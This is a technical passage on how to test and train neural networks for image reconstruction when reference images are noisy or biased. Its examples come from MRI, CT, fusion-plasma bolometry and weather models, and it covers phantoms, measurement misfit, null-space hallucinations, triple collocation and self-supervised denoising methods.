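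A low $g$ does not show that an image is accurate. A method that returned the same brain for every patient would have a $g$ of zero. Kleineisel and colleagues therefore also measured how well each method transmits a small change. They added a faint point of brightness $\beta$ to a single pixel $j$, simulated the new measurements, reconstructed the image again and subtracted the original reconstruction. With $T$ for the whole chain from object to image and $\delta_j$ for an image with a 1 in pixel $j$ and zeros elsewhere, the result is

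$$\frac{T(z+\beta\,\delta_j)-T(z)}{\beta}$$

This is the local point-spread function, and its width measures the blur at that pixel.

The four-pixel example shows what it looks like. Start with the uniform image of 2s and add 1 to the top-left pixel, so that the top row and the left column now add up to 5. Of all the images with the new totals, the smoothest differs from the original by

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&-0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

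Only three quarters of the added brightness appears in the right place. Some spreads to the neighbours, and the opposite corner becomes too dark. For any linear method $\hat z = Mx$, this response is a column of $MA$. The variances of the noise in the image are the diagonal entries of $M\Sigma M^{T}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise in the readings. A tester can calculate both without running repeats.

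In the brain scans, GRAPPA did not blur the image, compressed sensing blurred it most, and the two networks fell in between. The U-Net, which converts a flawed image directly into a clean one, was slightly sharper than the other network, which also uses the measurements at each stage. But only the U-Net replaced some real anatomy with false structure. The perturbation test missed this because it measures how the output changes, not whether it was right to begin with. The test also added only faint points, no brighter than 0.1% of the image's maximum, and a nonlinear method may treat a large lesion differently.

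### Phantoms through both methods

With a phantom, a tester can measure the whole error. The tester chooses an object $z$, computes its readings $x = Az+\varepsilon$, and gives the same readings to the reference algorithm $g$ and the network $f$. The tester can then compute three differences: the reference's error $g(x)-z$, the network's error $f(x)-z$, and $f(x)-g(x)$, which is the only one that a test on archived images can measure.

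Suppose the phantom contains a peak of height 1. The reference method reconstructs it at 0.71, and the network at 0.60. Of the 0.40 missing from the network's peak, 0.29 is also missing from the reference, and the other 0.11 is the network's own error. Better targets would help reduce the 0.29, and better training would help reduce the 0.11.

The phantom test has to include both the reference algorithm and the network trained on its reconstructions. The 2017 JET paper used a network trained on phantoms for its phantom test, so the result does not show how accurate the networks trained on the archive are. Peluso and colleagues tested a reference algorithm but no network.

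Phantoms reveal only the kinds of error that the simulation includes. Tamir and colleagues warn against the "inverse crime", in which researchers simulate the measurements with the same forward model that the reconstruction uses. Such a test omits every difference between the real instrument and the model. A more realistic test simulates the measurements on a finer grid and includes plausible sources of error, such as a miscalibrated detector or the local gas injection that Peluso and colleagues imitated.

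A network trained on real plasmas may fail on a flat disc phantom because no plasma looks like that, while a phantom that closely resembles the training images may be too easy a test. A useful set of phantoms would include features of different widths and bright spots in places where they are rare but physically possible.

### Comparing the output with the measurements

For real data there is no known object, but there are still the readings. Passing the network's image through the forward operator shows what the detectors should have recorded if the image were right. With $n$ readings and a noise level $\sigma_i$ for each, the average squared misfit is

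$$\frac{\chi^2}{n}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\big(x_i-[Af(x)]_i\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

A value near 1 means that the misfit is about as large as the noise. A much larger value means that the image, the forward operator or the noise estimate is wrong. A much smaller one suggests that the image reproduces the noise, or that the noise estimate is too high.

JET's algorithm looks for an image whose misfit to the readings equals the estimated noise, so its images should pass a test that compares misfit with noise, unless the readings are inconsistent with each other. The JET network's loss compares images only with other images, so the network can fail this test even when it matches the archive well. Small errors across many pixels may add up to a large misfit along a line of sight.

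The comparison should use the raw measurements rather than quantities that the network itself computed. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (Vandal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates winds from images taken by two weather satellites. A network computes how far each cloud or patch of water vapour appears to shift between images, which gives eight numbers per pixel. A solver then fits five unknowns to them: the height, two components of the wind and two of a position correction. The misfit shows whether a single moving feature could explain the network's eight numbers.

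When the researchers trained the network to reduce this misfit, some heights collapsed to about 3 km, even where the original network had found features much higher up. A network can reduce the misfit to zero by outputting no movement, because the resulting eight zeros fit together perfectly. The researchers prevented the collapse by penalizing heights that differed too much from the original network's.

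### False details that fit the measurements

Even with raw measurements, the test misses some errors completely. Let $d=f(x)-z$ be the network's error. Since $x=Az+\varepsilon$,

$$Af(x)-x = Ad-\varepsilon$$

An error in the null space has $Ad=0$ and leaves no trace in the misfit. Noise also hides errors that are merely close to the null space. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, work out what the test can guarantee. If the noise is never larger than $\eta$ and the output fits the readings to within $\eta$, the triangle inequality gives

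$$\lVert Ad\rVert \le \lVert Af(x)-x\rVert+\lVert\varepsilon\rVert \le 2\eta$$

So a false detail in an image that passes can change the readings by at most twice the noise limit, but this alone does not limit how large the detail can be in the image.

A limit on the detail itself requires some knowledge of which objects are plausible. Let $D$ be the distance between the two plausible objects that are farthest apart while still fitting the readings to within the noise. If a method returns one image for these readings, that image must be at least $D/2$ away from one of these two objects, and either could be the real one.

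In the four-pixel example with totals of 4 and no negative values, the two sharp diagonal images are furthest apart, with $D=8$. The uniform image is 4 away from both, so returning it gives the smallest possible worst-case error. A method that always returns the same diagonal is exactly right if that diagonal is the real object and off by 8 if the other one is, but its output fits the readings perfectly in both cases.

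Iagaru and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a method's outputs are realistic, fit the measurements and vary little for the same measurements, then the method must hallucinate realistic but false details for some objects. Changing the architecture cannot remove this limit, because the limit depends only on the measurements, the noise and the range of plausible objects.

In a small experiment on enlarging blurred images of handwritten digits, networks trained with more noise in their inputs produced more false digits, and in one case a 4 came out as a 9. All the outputs of the noise-trained networks still fitted their inputs to within the noise.

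The same paper describes a practical way to test a particular feature in an image. The tester takes a detail $d$ from another image and removes the part that would affect the measurements:

$$d_{\text{null}} = d - A^{+}A\,d$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. The tester then adds the remainder to the image and smooths the edges. If the altered image still looks realistic, the measurements cannot show which version is right.

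Iagaru and colleagues tried this on brain MRI at eightfold acceleration. They added and removed blood vessels, replaced a fluid-filled cavity and inserted a cyst. The altered images looked realistic, but none of the changes appeared in a standard U-Net's reconstructions, so the network would have missed such a cyst in a real patient. A larger mass looked very different after the projection, which means the measurements do contain evidence of it. In satellite images, they could change the apparent condition of buildings without affecting the coarser image that the network receives, but trying to remove a group of houses only blurred them.

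The test works for any linear forward operator, including JET's. If a physicist can remove a bright spot from a JET image in this way and still have a plausible plasma, the bolometer readings are not enough to establish that the spot is real. With so few readings per image, many small features would probably fail the test. The result depends on what the tester considers plausible, which is harder to judge for a plasma than for a brain.

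Searching an archive for different images with nearly the same measurements gives another estimate of $D$. The estimate can only be too low, because no archive contains every plausible object. On fastMRI, the search found no pairs close enough to use. In the JET archive, the search would be misleading, because the same algorithm produced all the images and turns similar readings into similar images even when the plasmas were different.

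### Independent observations

A measurement that was not used in the reconstruction can reveal errors that the original measurements could not. Suppose a fifth detector in the four-pixel example measures the sum of the top-left and bottom-right pixels. It records 8 for the real object, with its two bright spots, but the reading would be 4 for the uniform image. If no extra detector is available, a tester can leave one of the existing detectors out of the reconstruction and try to predict its reading from the resulting image, though leaving it out makes the reconstruction slightly worse.

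Weather forecasting has many such observations. *MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) compared seven AI weather models with 458 weather stations in India. The models' errors in surface temperature and wind were 15% to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5, on which all seven had trained at least in part. For forecasts 15 days ahead, the errors were about twice as large.

Part of the increase arises because a station measures conditions at one spot, while a forecast value represents an area about 25 km across. If this mismatch is as large as the forecast error and unrelated to it, it would be enough to explain an increase of 41%. The study shows that scores against ERA5 are too optimistic for someone who needs the temperature at a station, but not how much of the difference comes from errors in ERA5.

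Rainfall forecasts from GraphCast and the European Centre's AIFS agreed more closely with ERA5 than with India's rain gauges, although ERA5 uses no rainfall measurements from India. This suggests that the models learned some of ERA5's own rainfall errors. They also predicted slightly more rain than the gauges recorded, but Gupta and colleagues think the gauges probably recorded too little, partly because there are too few of them.

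Satellites have different weaknesses. AIFS's total cloud cover agreed well with images from the Indian satellite INSAT-3DS, except for some finer features. But the satellite observes only cloud tops, so the researchers had to return to ERA5 to check low, medium and high clouds separately.

Replacing one reanalysis with a similar product is a weaker test. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) scored three AI models and a physics-based one against ERA5, then repeated some comparisons with the European Centre's operational analyses. The results were broadly the same. But ERA5 comes from an earlier version of the forecasting system that produces those analyses, so the two datasets may share errors, and the study does not correct for errors in either.

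In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compare eight AI climate models trained on ERA5 and also use ERA5 as the truth. They acknowledge that observations poorly constrain ERA5's rainfall and some of its climate trends. For those quantities, the scores are better evidence that a model reproduces ERA5 than that it matches the real climate.

### Triple collocation

When every available dataset has errors of unknown size, comparing two of them gives only their combined error. With three, it is possible to estimate each error separately, using a method called triple collocation. Balasubramaniam and Ruf (2025), in *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products*, start from a simple model in which each dataset $q_i$ is a scaled and shifted version of the truth $y$ plus an error:

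$$q_i = a_i\,y + c_i + e_i$$

Assume that the errors are unrelated to the truth and to each other. Then the covariance of two different datasets comes only from the truth, so $C_{ij}=a_ia_jV$, where $V$ is the variance of $y$. The variance of dataset 1 also includes its own error, $C_{11}=a_1^2V+\sigma_1^2$. Combining these gives

$$\sigma_1^2 = C_{11}-\frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}}$$

Suppose the truth has a variance of 10, all the scales are 1, and the three datasets have error variances of 1, 2 and 4. Their variances are then 11, 12 and 14, and the covariance between any two of them is 10. From these variances and covariances alone, without the truth, the formula gives an error variance of $11-10\times10/10=1$ for dataset 1, and likewise 2 and 4 for the others.

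Constant offsets drop out of the covariances, so the method does not detect them. It also does not count a wrong scale as error, so a dataset that records every peak at 71% of its true height could have an error variance of zero. The errors can be expressed in the units of the truth only if at least one dataset has the right scale. In simulations by Balasubramaniam and Ruf, a scale that was wrong by 20% changed the estimated errors by about 20%.

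Other departures from the model matter less. The statistical distribution of the truth made little difference in the same simulations. In *The Effect of Error Non-Orthogonality on Triple Collocation Analyses*, Vogelzang, Stoffelen and Verhoef used 44,948 matched observations over the ocean to examine errors that depend on wind speed. These errors changed the relative calibration of the datasets but otherwise had little effect.

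Errors that two datasets share are much more serious. If the errors of datasets 1 and 2 have a covariance $k$, and all the scales are 1, the estimates become

$$\sigma_1^2-k,\qquad \sigma_2^2-k,\qquad \sigma_3^2+\frac{kV}{V+k}$$

The method counts the error shared by datasets 1 and 2 as part of the truth, so it underestimates their errors and overestimates those of dataset 3. In one of Balasubramaniam and Ruf's simulations, the method broke down once the correlation between two sets of errors passed about 30%.

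Such correlations are common because weather models use satellite data and satellite teams calibrate their products against weather models. Differences in resolution can have the same effect. If two detailed datasets both contain small-scale variations that a coarser one averages out, the method counts the missing detail as an error in the coarser dataset.

A network and its training targets are an extreme case of shared errors. Suppose the targets have an error variance of 4 and the network reproduces them with an additional independent error of variance 1, so its own error variance is 5. An independent observation has an error variance of 2, and the truth again has a variance of 10. The covariance of network and targets is $10+4=14$, while each has a covariance of 10 with the observation. The formula gives these results:

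| Dataset | True error variance | Estimate from triple collocation |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 4 | 0 |
| Network | 5 | 1 |
| Independent observation | 2 | 4.9 |

The targets appear perfect, and the most accurate dataset appears to be the worst. The estimate for the network is just its squared error against the reference, so triple collocation adds nothing to the ordinary held-out test.

Vandal and colleagues faced this problem when they evaluated their wind network. They used weather balloons and the operational satellite winds as the other two datasets and left out ERA5, which draws on both. Their network was about 0.5 m/s more accurate than the operational product in the water-vapour channels and less accurate in a long-wave infrared channel.

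However, they had also fine-tuned the network on balloon measurements. They tested it on different months, so it could not have memorized the noise in the test data, but it may have learned any systematic errors that appear in balloon measurements every month. They then trained a second network, designed to work with a single satellite, on the first one's output, so those two networks could not serve as separate datasets either.

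At JET, triple collocation would need two further measurements of the plasma's emission, independent of the bolometers and of each other.

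## Training on targets whose errors are random

Random errors average out of a network's output only if the network cannot predict them from its input. The simplest way to ensure this is to measure each object twice, so that the input and the target contain independent noise. When each object has been measured only once, researchers need another way to get this independence, usually by using some knowledge of the noise.

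### Two noisy copies of each object

Let the two copies of an object $y$ be $x_1=y+e_1$ and $x_2=y+e_2$. Noise2Noise, the method behind the earlier example with two readings, gives the network $x_1$ as input and $x_2$ as target, with the loss $\lVert f(x_1)-x_2\rVert^2$. The average loss is

$$E\lVert f(x_1)-x_2\rVert^2 = E\lVert f(x_1)-y\rVert^2 + E\lVert e_2\rVert^2 - 2E[(f(x_1)-y)\cdot e_2]$$

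This is the earlier formula for the reference error, with $x_2$ as the target. For a given object, $f(x_1)$ varies only with the first copy's noise, which is independent of $e_2$. The average of their product is therefore the product of their averages, and since $e_2$ averages to zero, the last term vanishes. The middle term is the noise variance, which doesn't depend on the network. So the network that minimizes this loss also minimizes the error against the clean object.

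Tachella and Davies point out that the proof assumes only that the target's noise averages to zero for each object and is independent of the input's noise. The distribution of the target's noise can be unknown, and the errors in the input can take any form.

In *Noise2Noise*, Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) trained a denoising network on 50,000 photographs with added Gaussian noise, once with clean targets and once with a second noisy copy of each photograph as the target. They tested both versions on three standard sets of images, with noise of standard deviation 25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The average PSNR was 31.63 dB with clean targets and 31.61 dB with noisy ones, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. With Poisson noise, the results were 30.59 and 30.57 dB.

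In these experiments the network improved even though its training loss did not fall. The network can't predict the noise in the target, so with noise of this size the squared error per pixel stays above $25^2=625$ on average. It still learns because each update averages over about 65,000 pixels per image, which cancels most of the noise. When Lehtinen and colleagues blurred the noise across neighbouring pixels, less of it cancelled and training took longer, but the final quality changed by no more than about 0.1 dB.

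Suitable pairs exist in several fields. Electron microscopes take many noisy images of the same specimen. In some radar images, the real and imaginary parts of the signal have independent noise, so one can serve as input and the other as target. Consecutive video frames are nearly suitable once software has corrected for movement.

### Choosing a loss that suits the noise

The proof holds only for squared error and a family of related losses. It fails for absolute error, which leads the network to output the median of the targets. The JET networks were trained to minimize absolute error, so training them on noisy pairs would require either noise with a median of zero or a different loss.

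Sometimes the mean is the wrong choice. Suppose a pixel's true brightness is 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1, and a fault replaces some of the targets with random values spread evenly over the scale. If the input reveals the true brightness but not which targets are faulty, the three natural summaries of the targets are:

| Targets replaced | Mean | Median | Most common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
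| 70% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Lehtinen and colleagues found the same pattern with real networks. Training with squared error shifted the colours towards grey. Absolute error worked well until about half the pixels were random. A third loss, which changes gradually during training so that the network's output approaches the most common value, produced little bias even when 90% of the pixels were random.

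A nonlinear conversion of the targets can also bias their average, as the logarithm did for low-dose CT. Computer-generated scenes have a very wide range of brightness, which software compresses for display. Lehtinen and colleagues found that networks trained on compressed noisy targets produced images that were visibly too dark. They got better results by compressing only the input and leaving the output and target uncompressed. To stop a few very bright pixels from dominating the loss, they divided each squared error by the square of the network's output plus a small constant.

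Cutting off part of the range of values causes a similar bias. If the true value is 0 and the noise is +1 or −1 equally often, a method that replaces negative values with zero returns 0 or 1, averaging 0.5. JET's algorithm does not allow negative pixels, so noise probably makes its images slightly too bright on average where the plasma is dark.

### One noisy copy with independent pixels

If only one noisy copy of an image is available and it serves as both input and target, the network can reach zero loss by copying its input, including the noise. Blind-spot methods prevent this by making the network predict each pixel without using that pixel's own value.

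*Noise2Void* (2018) trains a network to predict a pixel's noisy value without seeing it. At each training step, the method overwrites scattered pixels, each with the value of a random neighbour, and computes the loss only at those pixels, against their original noisy values. *Noise2Self*, by Batson and Royer, divides the image into groups of pixels and predicts each group from the others. The network can also be designed so that its output at a pixel cannot depend on the input there.

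The proof is the same as for Noise2Noise. Write $x_{-i}$ for all the pixels except pixel $i$. If the noise in pixel $i$ averages to zero and is independent of the noise in the others, then

$$E\big[(f_i(x_{-i})-y_i)\,e_i\big]=0$$

and the best output is $E[y_i\mid x_{-i}]$, the average true value given everything except the pixel itself. The noise can have any distribution, and the distribution can differ from pixel to pixel.

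The cost is that the network ignores a direct measurement of the pixel it is estimating. Suppose the surrounding pixels predict the true value with an error variance of $V$, and the pixel's own reading has a noise variance of $\sigma^2$. If all the errors are Gaussian, combining the two would give an error variance of

$$\frac{1}{1/V+1/\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma^2=1$ and a smooth object for which $V=0.25$, the blind-spot estimate has an error of 0.25 instead of 0.20, which is a small loss. The neighbours of an isolated bright point give almost no information about it, so a blind-spot network tends to erase the point. Batson and Royer got good results by giving the trained network the complete image, but Tachella and Davies note that no theory justifies this.

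Blind-spot training also fails if the noise is correlated between pixels. If the noise in two neighbouring pixels has a correlation of 0.5, a quarter of the noise variance in one is predictable from the noise in the other. In flat parts of the image, where noise is easy to tell from signal, the network learns to reproduce the predictable part of the noise.

### One noisy copy with known noise

If the noise is Gaussian and its strength is known, a network can use every pixel and still avoid copying the noise. The method is Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), after the statistician Charles Stein. With $x=y+e$ as both input and target, and $N$ pixels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average loss is

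$$E\lVert f(x)-x\rVert^2 = E\lVert f(x)-y\rVert^2 + N\sigma^2 - 2E[f(x)\cdot e]$$

The last term measures how much of the noise reappears in the output. It seems to require the true noise, but Stein proved that for Gaussian noise

$$E[f(x)\cdot e]=\sigma^2\,E\left[\sum_i \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Each derivative measures how strongly an output pixel responds to the same pixel in the input, which anyone can compute without the ground truth. Rearranging gives an estimate of the mean squared error against the clean image:

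$$\mathrm{SURE}=\frac{1}{N}\lVert f(x)-x\rVert^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\sum_i\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}-\sigma^2$$

A network that copies its input has a first term of 0 and derivatives of 1, so its estimated error is $\sigma^2$, which is correct. In the earlier example with one number, where signal and noise both have variance 1, a network that outputs $cx$ has an average estimated error of $2(1-c)^2+2c-1$. This reaches its minimum of 0.5 at $c=0.5$, which gives the best possible estimator, so training on SURE finds that estimator without a second reading.

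Computing every derivative would take too long for a large image, so software instead adds a tiny random pattern to the input, runs the network again and measures how much of the pattern appears in the output. For images, one test per training step is usually enough, because it averages over many pixels.

SURE requires an accurate value for the noise level $\sigma$. If the assumed value is too low, the network leaves noise in the image, and if it is too high, the network smooths too much. Tachella and Davies describe a test on handwritten digits in which errors of more than 10% in $\sigma$ could reduce quality significantly.

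A variant called UNSURE avoids the need to know $\sigma$ by requiring the derivatives to average to zero. This is a weaker version of the blind-spot rule, which requires every one of them to be zero. If the best possible denoiser has an error of $m$, the best one under this restriction has an error of

$$\frac{m}{1-m/\sigma^2}$$

The restriction raises the remaining error by only 11% when the best denoiser would remove 90% of the noise variance. If the best denoiser would remove only half, the restriction doubles the remaining error, so denoising no longer helps.

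### Adding more noise

Someone who can simulate the noise can also make a training pair from one noisy image. In the simplest version of Noisier2Noise, the input is $x'=x+\omega$, where $\omega$ is simulated noise with the same distribution as the real noise $e$, and the target is the original noisy image $x$. The network can't tell the two kinds of noise apart, so its best estimate of each is the same. It therefore learns to remove half of the noise it can identify, and doubling that correction gives the clean estimate:

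$$E[y\mid x']=2E[x\mid x']-x'$$

Recorrupted2Recorrupted builds the doubling into the training pair and allows an adjustable amount of extra noise. For Gaussian noise, it uses

$$x_1=x+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}\;\omega,\qquad x_2=x-\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\omega$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The covariance of the noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the variance of the real noise minus that of the simulated noise. If these are equal, the covariance is zero, and for Gaussian noise this makes the two copies independent. The Noise2Noise proof then applies.

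The noise variance rises to $\sigma^2/(1-\alpha)$ in the input and $\sigma^2/\alpha$ in the target. With $\alpha=0.1$, the variance is 11% higher than the original in the input and ten times the original in the target. A smaller $\alpha$ preserves more of the input but makes training less stable. Tachella and Davies recommend setting $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.2 and averaging the outputs for several noisy versions of the input at test time. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the loss converges to Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE).

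Software can split a photon count into an input and a target by assigning each photon to one or the other at random. If the original count follows a Poisson distribution, the two resulting counts are independent, and rescaling them gives both the right average.

These are the requirements of each method:

| Method | Copies needed | Requirements for the noise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise2Noise | 2 | Zero average in the target; independent between copies | A second measurement |
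| Noise2Void, Noise2Self | 1 | Zero average; independent between pixels | Loss of isolated detail |
| SURE | 1 | Gaussian with known strength and correlations; variants exist for Poisson noise | Sensitivity to a wrong noise level |
| Noisier2Noise, Recorrupted2Recorrupted | 1 | Known distribution that software can simulate | A noisier input |

### Why reconstruction spreads noise

Noise is often independent between detector readings but not between the pixels of a reconstructed image. Each reading contributes to many pixels, so an error in one reading changes them all together. In the four-pixel example, suppose the top-row detector reads 1 too high. The smallest least-squares correction to the image is

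$$\begin{pmatrix}0.375&0.375\\-0.125&-0.125\end{pmatrix}$$

The two top pixels have exactly the same error, so a blind-spot network could predict the noise in one from the other.

In CT, the links between errors are more extensive. *Progressive Masked Refinement Self-supervised Learning for Low-Dose CT Denoising* (2026) explains that each point in the image depends on a curve of readings across the projection angles, and that the curves for different points cross. It concludes that the noise is strongly correlated across the image. *Extendable Generalization Self-Supervised Diffusion for Low-Dose CT Reconstruction* (2025) says such correlations are why earlier self-supervised denoisers often did poorly on CT.

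One solution to correlated noise is to apply the blind-spot rule to the readings instead of the pixels. In *Self-Supervised Training for Low-Dose CT Reconstruction*, Unal, Ertas and Yildirim (2020) altered some of the readings, reconstructed and denoised an image, and compared the readings computed from that image with the original values of the altered ones. The method was not reliably better than a conventional reconstruction followed by a denoiser. On ten medical images with simulated noise, its best version had a PSNR of 25.9 dB against 25.6 dB for the conventional method with 32 projection angles, and 25.6 dB against 28.5 dB with 64.

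### Splitting the projections

*Noise2Inverse* (2020) restores independence between the noise in the input and the noise in the target by dividing the data before reconstruction. A CT scanner takes projections from many angles, each with its own noise. The method splits these projections into two groups and reconstructs an image from each, usually by filtered back-projection, which sharpens each projection and spreads its values back across the image along the lines they came from. The network then learns to turn one image into the other. In a version described in *Equivariance2Inverse* (2025), a quarter of the projections, evenly spaced, produce the target and the rest produce the input. Averaging the outputs for several splits then uses all the data.

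Noise2Inverse requires noise that averages to zero in the projections, and the reconstruction should be linear so that the noise also averages to zero in the image. On simulated CT scans, it outperformed ordinary image denoisers and total variation, a standard reconstruction method that favours images with few edges. *Enabling self-supervised learned primal dual with Noise2Inverse* (2026) extends the method to a network that also uses the measurements during reconstruction.

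The best way to split the data depends on the detector. Many X-ray detectors contain a scintillator, a layer that turns X-rays into light. The light spreads to neighbouring detector elements, so their noise is correlated, but noise in different projections stays independent. *Design Choices in Splitting-Based Self-Supervised Sparse-View CT Reconstruction* (2026) compared splits on simulated and real scans. Splitting by angle was more robust when noise was correlated between detector elements, while hiding a regular pattern of individual readings worked better when the noise was independent.

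### Bias that both reconstructions share

Splitting the data makes the noise independent, but it leaves the errors of the reconstruction method in place. Let $A_J$ be the forward operator for the target's projections and $M_J$ the linear method that reconstructs them, so that the target is $M_JA_Jz+M_J\varepsilon_J$. If $\hat z_K$ is the image from the other projections, the average loss is

$$E\lVert f(\hat z_K)-M_JA_Jz\rVert^2+E\lVert M_J\varepsilon_J\rVert^2$$

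The network therefore learns to estimate $M_JA_Jz$, the image that the method would produce from noiseless data, rather than the object $z$. The difference between the two, $(M_JA_J-I)z$, contains all the smoothing and artifacts that don't come from noise. If reconstructions use the same regularization and similar angles, this difference is nearly the same in each, and averaging any number of such reconstructions leaves it unchanged. For example, if smoothing lowers a peak from 1 to 0.71 in every reconstruction, the network learns to output a peak of 0.71.

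*Unsupervised denoising for sparse multi-spectral computed tomography* (Inkinen, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes this limit for scans with few projection angles. Such scans produce streaks even without noise. Inkinen and colleagues expect Noise2Inverse to approach a noise-free filtered back-projection, which still contains the streaks.

In one experiment, the input and target images were made from the same projections, but the input was smoothed and the target was sharp. With projections from many angles, the network sharpened its input without bringing back the noise. With few angles, streaks that the smoothing had suppressed in the input partly returned in the output, because the sharp targets contained them. Adding a penalty that favours edges that line up across X-ray energies suppressed the streaks. Too weak a penalty left some artifacts, and too strong a penalty blurred edges.

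A comparison by Zheng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Sparse-View X-Ray CT Reconstruction Using ℓ1 Prior with Learned Transform*, shows how badly noisy targets can work. They trained a network to improve images made from 123 projection angles. One version used the exact phantom as its target, and the other used filtered back-projections from all 984 angles. The errors are in Hounsfield units, scaled so that air is 0 and water is 1,000:

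| Image | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Input from 123 angles | 82.7 |
| Network trained on 984-angle reconstructions | 54.8 |
| Network trained on the exact phantom | 23.9 |

The network trained on reconstructions lost many structural details in the lungs and smoothed the bones too much. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons: the errors in the targets may not average to zero, and it is unclear which loss suits them. Smoothing in the targets may also have contributed, because the standard filtered back-projection used to make them includes a filter that suppresses fine detail. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, but it shows that a full scan is not automatically a good noisy target.

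The algebra suggests using a reconstruction with as little smoothing as possible for the target, even if it is noisier, because training can average out the extra noise but not the blur. For the 2-pixel-wide peak, reducing the blur in the target from 2 pixels to 0.5 raises the height from 0.71 to 0.97. The input can still be smoother, as long as it keeps the information the network needs.

At JET, splitting the lines of sight would leave only about 25 readings for each image. Splitting the data in time might work better. Each usable bolometer reading is an average of faster samples, so researchers could average the odd- and even-numbered samples separately to get two sets of readings. If the noise in successive samples is independent, they could give the network one set and use the reconstruction from the other as its target. This should remove many of the streaks caused by bolometer noise,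 but the algorithm's smoothing along the magnetic surfaces would remain.

### Denoising the references first

Another approach is to clean the targets before training the main network. Aali, Arvinte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust multi‐coil MRI reconstruction via self‐supervised denoising*, using complete fastMRI scans of brains and knees. They estimated the noise from empty parts of the images and trained a denoiser on the noisy scans with GSURE, a version of SURE that allows for a forward operator. They then used the denoised images to train two kinds of reconstruction network for shortened scans: an unrolled network and a diffusion model, which learns to generate realistic images by removing noise step by step.

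The original brain scans had a signal-to-noise ratio of 32 dB. The researchers added noise to make versions at 22 and 12 dB, where each drop of 10 dB means ten times the noise variance. These are the NRMSE scores for brain scans at fourfold acceleration, with the same noise level in training and testing:

| Network | Noise level | Noisy references | Denoised references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled | 32 dB | 0.082 | 0.083 |
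| Unrolled | 22 dB | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Unrolled | 12 dB | 0.256 | 0.169 |
| Diffusion | 32 dB | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| Diffusion | 22 dB | 0.145 | 0.133 |
| Diffusion | 12 dB | 0.285 | 0.233 |

Denoising the references made little difference at the original noise level but reduced the unrolled network's error by about a third at 12 dB. The diffusion model gave results as good with a tenth of the training images, denoised, as with the full noisy set.

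The benefit makes sense if the shortened training scans were subsets of the noisy references, as is usual in such experiments. The input and target would then share noise, which a network learns to copy instead of averaging out. Noisy references cause a further problem for diffusion models, which learn the whole distribution of their training images and so generated noisy images when trained on noisy scans.

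In theory, smoothing by the denoiser need not harm a network trained on squared error. Let $x_{\text{full}}$ be the complete noisy scan and $x$ the part of it that the network receives. An ideal denoiser outputs $E[y\mid x_{\text{full}}]$, and averaging that over all complete scans that share the same $x$ gives

$$E\big[E[y\mid x_{\text{full}}]\,\big|\,x\big]=E[y\mid x]$$

This is exactly what the network would learn from clean targets. Real denoisers are imperfect, though, and Aali and colleagues found that theirs distorted the images more as noise increased. When they trained an unrolled network on very noisy (4 dB) knee scans and tested it on the original 24 dB scans, denoised references raised the error from 0.303 to 0.415.

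All of these scores were measured against the original fastMRI images, which contain noise themselves. The added noise has a hundred times more variance at 12 dB than at 32 dB, so the improvement at 12 dB is convincing. The tiny differences at 32 dB are much weaker evidence, because a network could score better by keeping some of the noise in the original images.

### The cost of noisy targets

Noisy targets do not change what the ideal network learns, but they make it harder to learn from limited data. Lehtinen and colleagues show that the average of $N$ targets with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ has an error variance of $\sigma^2/N$. For linear regression with $p$ weights and $n$ examples, the extra error from limited data is roughly

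$$\frac{p}{n}\,(V+\sigma^2)$$

where $V$ is the error that remains even with unlimited data. With clean targets, $\sigma^2$ is zero. Reaching the same extra error with noisy targets therefore takes $1+\sigma^2/V$ times as many examples. In the example where signal and noise both have variance 1, $V$ is 0.5, so it takes three times as many.

Noise in the targets adds the most error when data are scarce. With 100 weights and 10,000 training examples, the total error in that example is about 0.505 with clean targets and 0.515 with noisy ones. With 1,000 training examples, the errors are roughly 0.55 and 0.65.

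Noisy targets slowed learning when Lehtinen and colleagues trained networks on 860 scenes to clean up computer-generated images made from 64 random light paths per pixel. The clean targets used about 131,000 paths per pixel. After 2,000 passes through the data, the network trained on clean targets reached 31.83 dB, and the one trained on noisy targets was 0.5 dB lower. The second network needed twice as many passes to reach 31.83 dB, and by then the first had improved further. They expected some difference to remain because the training set contained a limited number of noise patterns. But each noisy target took about a two-thousandth of the computing time of a clean one, so they could have made many more.

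They also compared ways of using a fixed total of 2,000 noisy exposures. The conventional way was to take 20 exposures of each of 100 photographs, use one as input and average the other 19 into a nearly clean target. Training on every possible pair of those exposures instead improved the PSNR by several tenths of a decibel. Taking only two exposures of each of 1,000 photographs improved it by several tenths more. At least for independent Gaussian noise, measuring many objects twice worked better than measuring a few objects enough times to get clean targets.

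## Training on raw measurements or simulated truth instead of reconstructions

A network trained on noisy reconstructions can average out their noise, but it still learns the smoothing that the reconstruction method applies to every image. To avoid this, researchers can use self-supervised training on the raw measurements, or train on simulated objects whose ground truth is known. Either way, something has to replace the reference method's regularization, which supplied information missing from the measurements.

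### Fitting the measurements is not enough

The obvious substitute for a target image is the measurement itself. The network computes an image $f(x)$ from the readings $x$, the forward operator converts the image back into readings, and the loss is the difference:

$$\lVert Af(x)-x\rVert^2$$

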